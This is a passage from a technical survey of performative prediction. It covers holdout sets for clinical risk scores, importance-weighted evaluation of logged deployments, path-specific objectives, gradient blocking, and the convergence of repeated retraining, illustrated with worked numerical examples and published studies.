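Holdout sets can also leak, because doctors who use the score every day may learn which patients it rates as high-risk and apply that knowledge to patients without a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest assigning some doctors only holdout patients. Another option is to give holdout patients a score based on expert opinion alone, without telling doctors which patients have it. This changes the default output from "no score" to "an expert's score".

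### The ethical cost and actual use

Holding out patients means denying some of them a tool that doctors believe would help. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) points out that the usual justification for randomised trials doesn't apply. Trials rely on equipoise, meaning uncertainty about which treatment is better. If a score has proved useful, that uncertainty is gone, and if it hasn't, there is little reason to keep updating it. The case for a holdout set has to rest on the harm that an outdated or biased score would do to everyone else.

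Asking for consent limits the training data to volunteers, who differ from other patients, so a score trained on them may be inaccurate for the groups that volunteer least. Randomising whole hospitals or regions ensures that patients in the same place receive the same care, but it creates differences between places, and a few unusual regions could bias the score. Chislett and colleagues favour random selection on statistical grounds but warn that doing it without consent could damage trust in the health service.

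They compare two real scores. SPARRA predicts the risk of emergency hospital admission over the next year for patients in Scotland. Family doctors treat it as one piece of information among many, and any harm from not having it is likely to be small and slow, so one could argue for a holdout set. The Epic Sepsis Model updates its prediction for hospital patients every 15 minutes and alerts staff to sepsis, which can kill quickly. Withholding those alerts would, in their view, be a gross violation of research ethics even with consent. But an inaccurate score also does the most harm in cases like this one, so the need for clean data is greatest there.

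Chislett and colleagues say that holdout sets are not yet standard, and neither their paper nor the one by Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describes a health service that uses them for routine retraining. The closest examples are trials. In the *PRERISK Study*, researchers randomly assigned patients with equal probability to have a pre-eclampsia score revealed or concealed. In the concealed group, no clinician, patient or researcher saw the score, and patients received routine care. In the revealed group, a score of 5% or more meant admission to hospital. The study aimed to test whether using the score helps, but its concealed group has the same structure as a set of withheld episodes. A trial in Wales introduced an emergency-admission score to primary care in randomly ordered stages, which also produced a temporary group without scores.

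Withholding forecasts is easier when little is at stake in a single case. Chislett and colleagues give the example of a social media platform that predicts clicks on advertisements. Manapat's *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models* describes adding randomness to the live decisions of fraud models at the payments company Stripe. Stripe never finds out whether a payment it blocked was fraudulent, so letting some of these payments through at random provides unbiased training data for the next model. This lets through some additional fraud, which a company can weigh against the value of the data.

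### Testing whether forecasts have any effect

Before paying for thousands of withheld episodes, a designer can use the random-assignment test in *Actions Have Consequences* to check whether forecasts influence outcomes at all. If the event's probability is a₀ after one prediction and a₁ after the other, and s is their sum, the paper estimates that each group needs

N = 3.84 × (2s − s²) / (2(a₀ − a₁)²)

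cases, where 3.84 is the threshold for significance at the 5% level.

Suppose the alarm service randomly publishes a forecast of either 0 or 0.4, and these forecasts lead to shortage rates of 0.2 and 0.4 respectively. The formula gives about 40 mornings per group. With groups of that size, the test would detect the influence only about half the time, because the expected test statistic is right at the threshold. An 80% chance of detection requires about 82 mornings per group. For a weaker influence that raises the rate from 0.2 to 0.21, the formula gives roughly 12,500 mornings per group.

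The researchers knew of no dataset built to study this kind of influence, so they adapted records from a fashion website that had placed recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. In the full data, the test detected an effect of position on clicks in the men's section but not in the women's. The effect was so small that the test found it in only 9% of random samples of 10,000 and 52% of samples of 100,000. Position is a display choice rather than a forecast, so these results show how the test performs on real data but not how often real forecasts influence outcomes.

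The test can also miss an influence entirely. If a forecast makes the event more likely for half of all people and less likely by the same amount for the rest, the average rate is the same whether forecasts are shown or withheld. The test can therefore show that forecasts affect the event, but it can't rule out an effect.

Another disadvantage of random predictions is that some of them are false, and people may act on them. A service that already withholds forecasts can instead compare withheld mornings with published ones. If the alarm service normally publishes 0.4 and withholds 5% of its forecasts, it would have an 80% chance of detecting its influence after about 680 mornings, 34 of them withheld. That takes less than two years, while learning the no-forecast rate to within 0.01 would take 88 years.

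## Can logged deployments be reweighted instead?

Waiting 88 years for enough mornings with withheld forecasts is hard to justify when a service already has years of records. Some logged mornings resemble mornings without forecasts, but they aren't a fair sample of all mornings. Importance weighting corrects for this by counting some mornings more heavily than others.

### Weighting forecasts that nobody used

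Start with a service that sometimes publishes nothing, but more often on some kinds of morning than on others. Let e(x) be the probability that it publishes nothing on a morning with features x. The estimated path-specific loss is the average, over all mornings, of

I · ℓ(p, Y) / e(x),

where I is 1 if the service published nothing and 0 otherwise. If it publishes nothing on a tenth of the mornings of some kind, each of those silent mornings counts ten times. Among mornings with features x, I equals 1 with probability e(x), which cancels the division, so the average comes out at E[ℓ(p, Y_default)].

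In the refinery example, the refinery is down one morning in ten. Without a forecast, the shortage rate is 0.65 on those mornings and 0.15 on the rest. A nervous operator might withhold 2% of forecasts when the refinery is down and 10% otherwise. Over 10,000 mornings, that gives 20 mornings without a forecast when the refinery is down, 13 of them with shortages, and 900 when it is running, 135 of them with shortages. The raw shortage rate is 148/920, or 0.16. Weighting each of these mornings by the inverse of its withholding probability, 50 when the refinery is down and 10 otherwise, gives (13 × 50 + 135 × 10)/10,000 = 0.20, the true shortage rate without forecasts.

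The same formula can be applied to forecasts that the service published but nobody used, such as a risk score that a doctor never opened. The designer then has to estimate e(x) from the log, and x has to include everything that affects both whether the doctor ignores the score and how the patient fares.

### Weighting by the readers' reaction

A service that publishes every morning has no silent mornings to weight. It may still have mornings on which readers happened to react as they would have without a forecast. A second estimator keeps the published cases and gives each one the weight

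w = P(reaction | default, x) / P(reaction | forecast, x).

To derive it, write b for the reaction. Under the default output, the expected loss for features x is

Σ_b P(b | default, x) · E[ℓ(p, Y) | b, x].

Multiplying and dividing each term by P(b | forecast, x) gives

Σ_b P(b | forecast, x) · w(b) · E[ℓ(p, Y) | b, x],

which is the average weighted loss in the log. The logged outcomes can replace the default ones because the forecast affects the outcome only through b.

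Armstrong's formula for agents that must ignore certain routes of influence has the same structure. The agent picks the action a with the highest value of

Σ_b P(b | default) · E[score | b, a].

The default action determines how often each value of the banned variable b occurs, while a still affects the score by every other route. A forecast has no other route to the outcome, so it appears only in the scoring formula. We can therefore score every candidate forecast from one log by using the published forecast to compute the weights and putting the candidate into the loss.

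Suppose the alarm service published 0.4 on 1,000 mornings. Readers stayed calm on 600 of them, with 120 shortages, and panicked on the other 400, with 280 shortages. The raw shortage rate is 0.40. If readers never panic without a forecast, the panic mornings get a weight of 0 and the calm ones get 1/0.6, or 1.67, so the weighted rate is 120 × 1.67/1,000 = 0.20. If they would panic on one morning in ten without a forecast, the weights are 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 for calm mornings and 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 for panic mornings, and the weighted rate is 0.25.

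The weights depend on how often readers panic when no forecast is published, which a log of published mornings can't show. An error of 0.1 in that rate shifts the alarm's answer by 0.05. Withholding the forecast on some mornings provides an estimate of the rate, and this takes far fewer withheld mornings than measuring shortages directly. If readers panic on 10% of mornings without a forecast, and a long log has already established the shortage rates with and without panic, 225 withheld mornings give the no-forecast shortage rate a standard error of 0.01. Counting shortages on withheld mornings alone would take 1,875 mornings to reach the same precision.

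### How much of the log is left

Unequal weights reduce precision. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is the number of equally weighted cases that would give about the same precision. With 600 weights of 1.67 and 400 zeros, the effective sample size is 600, or 60% of the log. The table assumes that nobody panics without a forecast.

| Forecast published every morning | Weight of a calm morning | Effective share of the log | Mornings for a standard error of 0.01 |
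|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 80% | 2,000 (5.5 years) |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 60% | 2,667 (7.3 years) |
| 0.95 | 20 | 5% | 32,000 (88 years) |

At 0.95, reweighting takes as long as withholding 5% of forecasts, because readers are calm on only 5% of mornings.

The weights multiply over several steps. If the default requires calm through ten consecutive forecasts of 0.4, only 0.6¹⁰ of the logged episodes count, or about six in a thousand, each with a weight of about 165.

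### What the weights assume

The estimator requires overlap, meaning that any reaction that can occur under the default must also have some chance of occurring under the published forecast. The designer can detect poor overlap because some weights become enormous, but the remaining assumptions can fail without any sign in the weights.

The log has to record the reaction correctly. If it lists a fifth of the panics in the example above as calm, it shows 680 calm mornings with 176 shortages, and the estimate rises from 0.20 to 0.26. All of the forecast's influence on shortages also has to pass through the recorded reaction. If fuel suppliers read the forecast and send extra tankers, weighting by the public's reaction leaves the effect of those tankers in the estimate.

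Reweighting requires that nothing missing from the log affects both the readers' reaction and the outcome. In the earlier refinery-fire example, if the log omits the rumours, weighting gives 0.17 instead of 0.20, as the fitted simulator did. If the log records them, the designer can calculate separate weights for mornings with and without rumours. Readers stay calm on 40% of mornings with rumours and 80% of the others, so calm mornings get weights of 2.5 and 1.25 respectively. In 1,000 mornings, 60 shortages fall on calm mornings with rumours and 40 on calm mornings without them, so the weighted estimate is (60 × 2.5 + 40 × 1.25) / 1,000 = 0.20. If the objective leaves some paths open, the designer also has to rule out a recanting witness.

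### Why a deterministic predictor leaves no overlap

Some logs record forecasts and outcomes but not reactions. The designer can then use the probabilities of the forecasts themselves, and weight each case by

P(forecast | default, x) / P(forecast | log, x).

A deterministic predictor publishes only one forecast for given features, so every other forecast has probability zero. If the default forecast is one of those others, the denominator is zero and the log contains none of the cases the designer needs.

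If the log does include reactions, variation in how readers react can replace the missing variation in forecasts. The alarm service in the example publishes 0.4 every morning, yet readers stay calm on 60% of mornings. This fails when the forecast completely determines the reaction. If a hospital treats every patient whose predicted risk exceeds 25%, its log contains no untreated patients with a predicted risk of 30%.

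Changes to the model over time can partly solve this. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) considers hospitals that keep updating the risk model and the treatment threshold. For each patient, the method calculates what the risk score would have been under the models and thresholds that applied to earlier patients. It then uses earlier untreated patients with similar sets of scores to estimate the patient's outcome without treatment. For example, a patient above this year's threshold may resemble an untreated patient who fell below last year's. If the model and threshold have never changed, only patients close to the threshold can be compared.

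### Dealing with large weights

Even with overlap, a few cases can dominate the estimate. Suppose the alarm service publishes 0.95 when the refinery is down and 0.2 otherwise, and nobody panics when it publishes nothing. A calm morning then gets a weight of 20 if the refinery is down and 1.25 if it isn't. Over 10,000 mornings, there are about 50 calm mornings with the refinery down and 7,200 with it running. Together, these roughly 7,250 calm mornings have an effective sample size of 3,200.

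| Estimator | Average estimate (true rate 0.20) | Standard error with 10,000 mornings |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weights | 0.20 | 0.012 |
| Weights clipped at 5 | 0.15 | 0.005 |
| Self-normalised weights | very close to 0.20 | 0.010 |
| Doubly robust, with a correct outcome model | 0.20 | 0.008 |

Clipping replaces every weight above a limit with the limit. This reduces the variance but introduces bias, because the clipped cases no longer count as much as they should. Here the bias is −0.05, since the clipped mornings are the ones with the most shortages. With 10,000 mornings, clipping makes the typical error about four times as large, but with only 100, it reduces the typical error from 0.12 to 0.07.

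Self-normalisation divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases. If 630 of the 1,000 mornings at p = 0.4 happen to be calm and 126 of those have shortages, plain weighting gives 0.21, because the log contains more calm mornings than expected. Dividing by the total weight corrects this to 0.20. It also prevents impossible estimates. In a log of 20 mornings at p = 0.95, two calm mornings with shortages would give a plain estimate of 2. Self-normalisation introduces a small bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. A forecaster trained on weighted squared error self-normalises automatically, since the forecast that minimises Σw(p − Y)² is ΣwY/Σw.

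A doubly robust estimator combines the weights with a model g(x) of the outcome under the default reaction:

average of g(x) + average of w · (Y − g(x)).

This is the simulator correction from earlier, with weighted log cases in place of randomly withheld ones. The estimate approaches the right answer if either the weights or the model is correct. Suppose the model wrongly predicts 0.3 every morning. With correct weights, the second term averages −0.1 and the result is 0.20. If the model is correct but the designer uses a weight of 10 where 20 is right, the errors Y − g(x) average zero within each kind of morning, and the result is again 0.20. With both mistakes, the result is 0.18. A good model also reduces the variance, because the large weights then multiply small errors instead of whole outcomes.

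### Learning treatment rules from HIV records

Researchers have optimised a path-specific objective on real medical logs. Some HIV drugs are chemically effective but hard to keep taking, and a record of treatments and outcomes mixes the two effects. Nabi, Kanki and Shpitser (2018), in *Estimation of Personalized Effects Associated With Causal Pathways*, looked for treatment rules that maximise the chemical effect, with drug toxicity and patients' adherence held at the levels a reference drug would produce. *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2017) gives a general algorithm for working out which rules of this kind researchers can evaluate from data.

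For a single decision, their weighted estimator uses only patients whose actual treatment matches the rule, and multiplies each outcome by

1 / P(treatment | patient) × P(adherence | reference drug, patient) / P(adherence | chosen drug, patient).

The first factor corrects for doctors' choices, and the second replaces the cut path. The doubly robust version uses separate models for treatment, adherence and outcome, and at least two of them must be correct.

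For several decisions, the method works backwards from the last. A weighted regression estimates the value of each treatment given the patient's history, and its result becomes the target for the regression one step earlier. Each regression uses only its own step's adherence ratio, so the ratios don't multiply as in the ten-forecast example. However, the regression model has to be correct at every step.

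This longitudinal objective avoids the recanting witness by cutting only the arrows from treatment to adherence and toxicity. Some incentive remains, as it did after the cut was moved in the recommender example, because the objective can still credit a drug for changing later adherence by improving health early on.

Nabi and colleagues tried four methods on records of more than 50,000 HIV patients in Nigeria. The outcome was the logarithm of the CD4 count, a measure of immune function, taken after six months when there was one decision and after one year when there were two. The table gives the estimated averages with 95% intervals.

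| Method | Path-specific rule | Ordinary rule | Treatments actually given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of every step, two decisions | 6.89 (5.76–7.10) | 6.79 (5.68–6.90) | 5.64 |
| Weighted regressions, two decisions | 7.34 (6.10–7.55) | 6.89 (5.82–7.12) | 5.64 |
| Search over simple rules, one decision | 5.58 (5.54–5.62) | 5.56 (5.55–5.58) | 5.54 |
| Model of the treatment's effect, one decision | 5.62 (5.50–5.67) | 5.79 (5.59–6.04) | 5.54 |

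These figures are weak evidence that the path-specific rules help patients. In every row, the intervals for the two rules overlap, and in the last row the ordinary rule has the higher estimate. The path-specific figures also assume that all patients adhere to treatment as they would on the reference drug, which patients on other drugs wouldn't do. If the logarithms are natural, as their size suggests, 7.34 means about 1,540 cells per cubic millimetre. That is above the normal range of 500 to 1,500 that the paper gives, so errors in the models are a more likely explanation than a recovery that large.

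The recommended rule depended on the objective. In the search over simple rules that chose between two groups of drugs by CD4 count, the best threshold was 550 for the path-specific objective and 250 for the ordinary one.

### Cutting the effect of race on decisions

In *Learning Optimal Fair Policies*, Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2018) use similar weights for a different purpose. They first adjust the estimated distribution of the data so that a sensitive attribute, such as race, has no effect on decisions or outcomes along the paths that the designer forbids. They then learn the best policy for the adjusted distribution.

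In synthetic data with 5,000 cases, the unrestricted policies earned 7.2 and 7.6 under two learning methods, and the restricted ones earned 6.1 and 6.3. The policy that generated the data earned 4.8. Ignoring the forbidden paths lowered the result by more than a point in this example.

They also used records of 5,278 American defendants with scores from COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. The restricted policy allowed race to matter only through prior convictions. It usually narrowed the racial gap in detention but didn't close it, and the result depended on how much harm the researchers assumed came from releasing someone who reoffends. The data contained no measure of a decision's value, so the researchers made one up. The results are therefore an illustration of the method, not a policy recommendation.

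New cases still come from the real, unadjusted world. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) describes this difficulty for job applicants. Nabi and colleagues therefore don't let the policy use a new person's recorded race or prior convictions directly. They average over those variables instead, which discards information. A forecaster could face a similar mismatch if past forecasts have already shaped its inputs.

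*Pragmatic Fairness* (2023) objects to the complex counterfactual calculations and to the reliance on manipulating the sensitive attribute. The second objection doesn't apply to forecasts, because a service can decide what to publish.

### Clinical risk under a hypothetical treatment policy

Clinical researchers often want to know what a patient's risk would be without a certain treatment. The standard weighting method drops each patient's records after treatment starts and gives more weight to similar patients who remain untreated. *Dynamic risk assessment by landmark modeling* uses such weights to update a patient's risk estimate over time. *Prediction under interventions* (2023) uses them to test forecasts. It groups patients by predicted risk and compares each group's prediction with the weighted event rate among patients who followed the treatment policy in question.

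Dropping records without weighting the rest would distort the sample. *Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands* explains that in clinical trials, this undoes the balance that randomisation created. But the weights can grow quickly. If 5% of untreated low-risk patients and 20% of untreated high-risk patients start treatment each month, 54% of the low-risk group and 7% of the high-risk group remain untreated after a year, with weights of 1.9 and 14.6.

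"Nobody treated" is a different default from "no score", because doctors treat some patients without seeing a score. Suppose patients have a 50% risk without treatment and a 10% risk with it, and doctors treat 80% of them when they see the score and 30% when they don't. The logged risk is then 18%, while the risk would be 50% if nobody were treated and 38% if doctors had no score. Reaction weights of 0.3/0.8 for treated patients and 0.7/0.2 for untreated ones recover the 38% from the log. A holdout set in which doctors don't see the score estimates it directly.

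Recent work often imputes counterfactual outcomes instead of reweighting observed ones. In *Predicting disease progression under a "treatment-naive" counterfactual scenario*, Zugna, Destefanis and colleagues (2026) studied 710 Italian men with prostate cancer, 302 of whom had their prostate removed within six months of diagnosis. They fitted monthly models of cancer spread and of death from other causes, then used them to simulate about ten times as many patients, none of whom had surgery. A risk model refitted to this simulated data ranked the simulated patients about as well as the original model did (an AUC of 0.84 against 0.83, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

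The small difference may be a poor guide to the real effect of surgery, because only 48 of the actual patients developed metastases within five years. In the records, surgery was also associated with a 61% lower rate of death from other causes, probably because surgeons preferred to operate on healthier men. If so, the simulation overstates how many men would die of other causes without surgery. Zugna and colleagues note that their confidence intervals don't include the uncertainty in the simulation model.

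*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) holds a mediator at its default value inside the prediction model. In its example, medication lowers a patient's systolic blood pressure from 140 to 130. An ordinary correction for treatment counts the benefit twice at the next visit, once for the drug and once for the lower pressure. The paper's model keeps the pressure at its untreated value of 140 and adds the drug's effect once. In British records of 4 million people, this removed the inconsistency between visits without making the model worse at ranking patients by risk.

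They then extended the approach to several treatments at once, which made predictions less accurate. Using an ordinary prediction for the first visit and causal estimates only for later changes reduced the average gap between predicted and observed risk from 0.005 to 0.001. The approach avoids weights, but it requires a correct causal graph, and carrying the old blood pressure forward assumes it would have stayed the same without the drug.

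Another option is to choose a default closer to actual practice. *Semiparametric Inference for Counterfactual Regression under Intervention-Driven Shift* (2025) predicts outcomes under incremental interventions, which shift the odds of treatment instead of fixing it for everyone. For the alarm at p = 0.95, halving the odds of panic lowers its probability to 0.905 and caps the weights at 2, compared with 20 for a world without panic. But the resulting shortage rate of 0.65 is for a world with slightly less panic than now, not one without forecasts.

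### Forecasts that leave the reaction open

A forecaster can give a separate probability for each possible reaction instead of choosing a default one. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* develops this approach. The alarm service would report that a shortage has a probability of 0.2 if readers stay calm and 0.7 if they panic. Neither number depends on what the service publishes. Anyone who wants the probability of a shortage without a forecast can then average the two, weighted by how likely panic would be in that case.

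Fitting these numbers to a log is ordinary supervised learning, with the reaction as an extra input. The paper proves that if the model is flexible enough and every reaction keeps some chance of occurring, one round of fitting finds the correct forecast and retraining doesn't change it.

Scoring a forecaster on its published conditional forecasts is harder. In the paper's example, an event has a probability of 0.5 if the reader takes one action and 0.25 if the reader takes another, and the reader picks the action with the higher forecast. If the forecasts are honest, the reader takes the first action and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster falsely gives 0.2 for the first action, the reader takes the second, so the false forecast is never tested and the expected error falls to 0.19. The paper proves that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent such manipulation in general, even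 when every action keeps some chance of being chosen.

One remedy divides each score by the probability of the reaction that occurred. For the alarm, the expected loss is then

[(f_calm − 0.2)² + 0.16] + [(f_panic − 0.7)² + 0.21],

where f_calm and f_panic are the two forecasts. Readers' behaviour has dropped out, so the forecaster gains nothing by changing it. But this brings back importance weights along with the need for overlap, and whoever does the scoring has to know how likely each reaction was.

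The paper also proposes estimating only the inaccuracy and leaving out the unpredictability that the forecaster could exploit. For n cases with the same reaction, an observed rate r and a forecast f, the estimate is

(r − f)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

With ten calm mornings, three of which had shortages, and a forecast of 0.2, this gives 0.010 − 0.023 = −0.013. The estimate can be negative even though a true squared error can't, but it is right on average. The method needs at least two outcomes for each reaction that occurs under a given forecast. In small simulations, this estimate was unbiased, while simpler versions of both remedies were biased in small samples.

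Another proposal rewards the forecaster according to how well the reader's action turns out. Forecasts that lead to the best action then receive the highest reward, but the forecaster also has the stake in the outcome that a path-specific objective is meant to remove.

All of this assumes that the designer can list the possible reactions and that the forecast influences the outcome only through those reactions. Conditional forecasts also leave readers with more to work out. Someone deciding how much fuel to buy still has to guess how many other people will panic. If the service also publishes a forecast of the panic, that forecast may change how many people panic.

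## What does blocking the gradient achieve?

Simulation, withholding and reweighting are all attempts to score a forecast against an outcome that it didn't influence. Gradient blocking keeps the outcomes that actually followed the forecast and changes only how training responds to them. It is easy to implement, often in a single line of code, but it doesn't train the predictor to give the no-forecast answer.

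### Where the stop-gradient goes

Gradient descent computes how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation is the standard way to compute these slopes. The program records every calculation between the parameters and the loss, then works backwards through the record, multiplying the slopes of successive steps. If a differentiable simulator (one made entirely of smooth formulas) connects the forecast to the outcome, backpropagation passes through the simulator too, and the slopes include the forecast's effect on the world.

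For the alarm service, such a simulator needs three lines:

1. probability of panic: b = p
2. probability of a shortage: q = 0.2 + 0.5b
3. expected loss: p² − 2pq + q

The forecast p affects the last line both directly and through b and q. At p = 0.2, q is 0.3, so the direct slope is 2p − 2q = −0.2. The slope through the readers is 0.5 × (1 − 2p) = 0.3. The total slope is 0.1, so gradient descent lowers the forecast.

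A stop-gradient on the first line passes the value of p forward to the readers but sets that step's slope to zero when the gradient is computed. Only the −0.2 remains in the gradient, so gradient descent now raises the forecast. The simulated readers panic as often as before. Treutlein and Hudson point out that no mathematical function equals its input everywhere and has a slope of zero, so the stop-gradient is an instruction to the software, named "detach" in PyTorch.

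When the objective leaves some paths open, the designer puts a stop-gradient on every cut arrow and on no others. If fuel suppliers also react to the alarm and the simulator includes them, a stop-gradient on only the public's panic still lets the service gain by influencing suppliers.

### The missing term

Oesterheld and colleagues derive both gradients for any smooth proper scoring rule. Let S(p, q) be the expected score of forecast p when the event has probability q, with higher scores better. Let G(p) = S(p, p) be the expected score of a forecast that turns out to be accurate, and let g(p) be the slope of G. For a yes-or-no event the gradients are:

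- full: g′(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)g(p)
- truncated: g′(p)(f(p) − p)

The shared term pulls the forecast towards the rate at which the event happens. The stop-gradient removes the other term, f′(p)g(p), which is the incentive to steer the event. Here f′(p) is the forecast's influence on the event, and g(p) is the gain in score when the event becomes more likely. For squared error, g(p) = 2p − 1, so forecasts below one half score better when the event becomes rarer, and forecasts above one half score better when it becomes more common.

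If g′(p) is positive, the truncated gradient is zero only at fixed points, where f(p) = p, so training can settle only there. The path-specific objective generally has a different optimum, because a stop-gradient changes the gradient but the outcome still depends on the current forecast. At p = 0.2, the truncated gradient is the gradient of a path-specific loss whose default output is "publish 0.2". The event rate under that default is 0.3, so training moves the forecast towards 0.3. As the forecast rises, so does the default, which raises the target further.

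To keep the target at 0.2, the designer must also replace the value passed forward with the readers' reaction to silence. This two-pass simulation method makes the stop-gradient unnecessary because the imposed reaction no longer depends on p.

### Ordinary training already leaves the term out

A service that learns from real outcomes has no simulator to differentiate. It publishes p, observes Y and takes a gradient step on (p − Y)², treating the recorded Y as a constant. At p = 0.2, a shortage follows on 30% of mornings, when the slope is 2(0.2 − 1) = −1.6. On the other 70%, the slope is 2(0.2 − 0) = 0.4. The average slope is −0.2, the same as the truncated gradient.

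Oesterheld and colleagues show that this holds in general, because supervised learning differentiates each observed score and then averages the results, whereas the full gradient is the derivative of the average score. Adding a stop-gradient to ordinary supervised training on logged outcomes would therefore change nothing.

Other training methods restore the missing term. Policy-gradient methods, also called score-function methods, randomise the system's outputs and make those that led to better results more likely. Suppose the alarm service publishes forecasts of 0.1 and 0.3 equally often. The average losses are 0.21 for 0.1 and 0.23 for 0.3, so training shifts towards 0.1 and away from the fixed point. The method never differentiates the readers' response, but it still accounts for that response because it scores each forecast on the outcomes that the forecast helped to produce.

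A learned value function has the same effect, because its estimates approach S(p, f(p)), which is highest at a forecast of 0.

Some methods in performative prediction estimate the missing term to reach the performative optimum. For example, if raising the alarm service's forecast from 0.2 to 0.3 raised the shortage rate from 0.30 to 0.35, the service could infer a slope of 0.5 and add 0.5 × (1 − 2p) to its gradient. It could instead use the slope for a path-specific objective, by extrapolating back to the shortage rate with no forecast. This requires the same assumptions as when a log contains only published forecasts.

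The pull to steer can be hard to detect in noisy data. At p = 0.2, the average supervised slope is twice its standard error after 84 mornings. For the difference in loss between forecasts of 0.1 and 0.3 to reach twice its standard error, each forecast must be tried on about 1,560 mornings, or 3,120 in total. A daily alarm service would therefore need more than eight years to learn to steer by comparing losses, but a website that makes millions of predictions a day could learn it very quickly.

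### From 0.2 to 0.4, or to 0

In 2020, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, with Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, analysed two procedures that never use the missing term. Repeated risk minimisation finds the best model for the data that the last model produced, deploys it and starts again. Repeated gradient descent takes one gradient step per round instead of refitting completely.

Repeated risk minimisation is the refitting that moves the alarm service's forecast from 0.2 towards 0.4. If the service starts by publishing 0, the first refit gives the path-specific answer, 0.2, because nobody panics at a forecast of zero. The next refit gives a different answer, because readers have reacted to the 0.2 forecast. More generally, a model trained only on data from before its first deployment estimates the no-forecast outcome, and retraining on later data moves its estimate away from that outcome.

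The table starts each procedure at 0.2 and gives both gradient methods a step size of 0.1.

| Updates | Complete refit | Blocked gradient | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.00 |

Blocking the gradient removes the incentive to publish a falsely reassuring 0, but the resulting forecast of 0.4 doubles the shortage rate compared with publishing nothing. The catastrophe example, in which panic raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.9, is more worrying. Repeated refitting moves the forecast from 0.3 to 0.48, 0.59 and 0.65, towards a fixed point of 0.75. No step rewards the system for causing a catastrophe, yet the probability ends up two and a half times as high as if the system had published nothing.

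The no-forecast answer, the fixed point and the performative optimum don't always come in the same order. In the 2020 paper's coin example, a feature X is 1 or −1, the model forecasts ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX. The best θ is μ when forecasts have no effect, μ/(1 − ε) at the fixed point and μ/(1 − 2ε) at the performative optimum. With μ and ε both 0.2, the forecasts for X = 1 are 0.70, 0.75 and 0.83. The optimum here lies beyond the fixed point, but in the alarm example the two lie on opposite sides of the no-forecast answer.

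Blocking the gradient sometimes makes no difference to the final forecast. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues) describes how forecasts of a long journey can put drivers off a route. Suppose rain adds 11 minutes when drivers see the normal forecast, and each extra minute in the forecast reduces the traffic delay by 0.1 minutes. The fixed point is a forecast of 10 extra minutes. This is also the performative optimum, because the example has no remaining randomness that the forecaster could reduce by steering drivers. The path-specific answer, with the normal forecast as the default, is 11 extra minutes.

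### When retraining settles

For a yes-or-no event, Treutlein and Hudson prove that a forecast is performatively stable, meaning that refitting to the outcomes it produces doesn't change it, if and only if it is a fixed point. They also show that complete refitting converges to a fixed point from nearby if the slope of the response there is between −1 and 1. Small gradient steps need only a slope below 1 and some smoothness.

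The difference matters when raising the forecast makes the event much less likely. Suppose that near a fixed point of 0.4, raising the forecast by 0.1 prompts suppliers to send enough fuel to lower the shortage rate by 0.15. A service that starts at 0.42 and refits completely each time moves to 0.37, then 0.445, then about 0.33, getting farther from 0.4 with each refit. Gradient steps of size 0.1 instead halve the distance to 0.4 each time.

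Neither condition helps if no fixed point exists, as in the Covid case. In a similar example from Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's 2020 paper, complete refitting makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Small gradient steps would keep the prediction near the threshold of one half, where it is off by about one half every time.

For models with many parameters, the 2020 paper shows that repeated risk minimisation converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β, and can fail to converge if ε ≥ γ/β. Here ε is the largest distance that the data distribution can move per unit change in the parameters, γ is the least curvature of the loss, and β is a limit on how quickly the loss's slope can change. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that the same threshold applies to repeated gradient descent. For the alarm under squared error, ε is 0.5, which is below the threshold of γ/β = 1.

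Neural networks don't satisfy the curvature condition, because their loss isn't convex in their parameters. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, avoid the problem by assuming that people respond to a model's predictions and not to its parameters. The loss then only has to be strongly convex in the predictions, as squared error is. If the response is weak enough, retraining converges to stable predictions, or only gets near them when the set of functions the network can represent isn't convex.

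The guarantee requires each refit to find the best network for its data, which real training may not do. It also requires that no model makes a previously possible case impossible. Mofakhami and colleagues trained networks on real data until their predictions stabilized. They simulated people's reaction to the model, with rejected applicants changing some of their features and reapplying.

### How often to deploy

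Convergence also depends on how often a service publishes an updated model. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compared publishing after every gradient step ("greedy" deployment) with collecting several cases and taking several steps before publishing ("lazy" deployment). In their synthetic test, the model estimates the mean of a quantity with a standard deviation of 0.1, and publishing the estimate θ moves the true mean to 10 + εθ.

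| Strength of influence, ε | Fixed point | Better deployment method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12.5 | Greedy |
| 0.6 | 25 | Depends on how long training runs |
| 0.9 | 100 | Lazy |

The paper reports only that greedy deployment does better under weak influence and lazy deployment does better under strong influence, so the entry for 0.6 is my guess. If silence has the same effect as publishing 0, the path-specific answer is 10 in every row, and at ε = 0.9 the fixed point overestimates the no-forecast mean by a factor of ten.

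Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also used a credit-scoring simulator in which loan applicants adjust their features to suit the bank's model. Its threshold γ/β is about 0.01. Greedy deployment was preferable at ε = 0.001. At ε = 100, far outside the range the theory covers, lazy deployment did much better than greedy deployment and improved further when the bank collected more cases between deployments.

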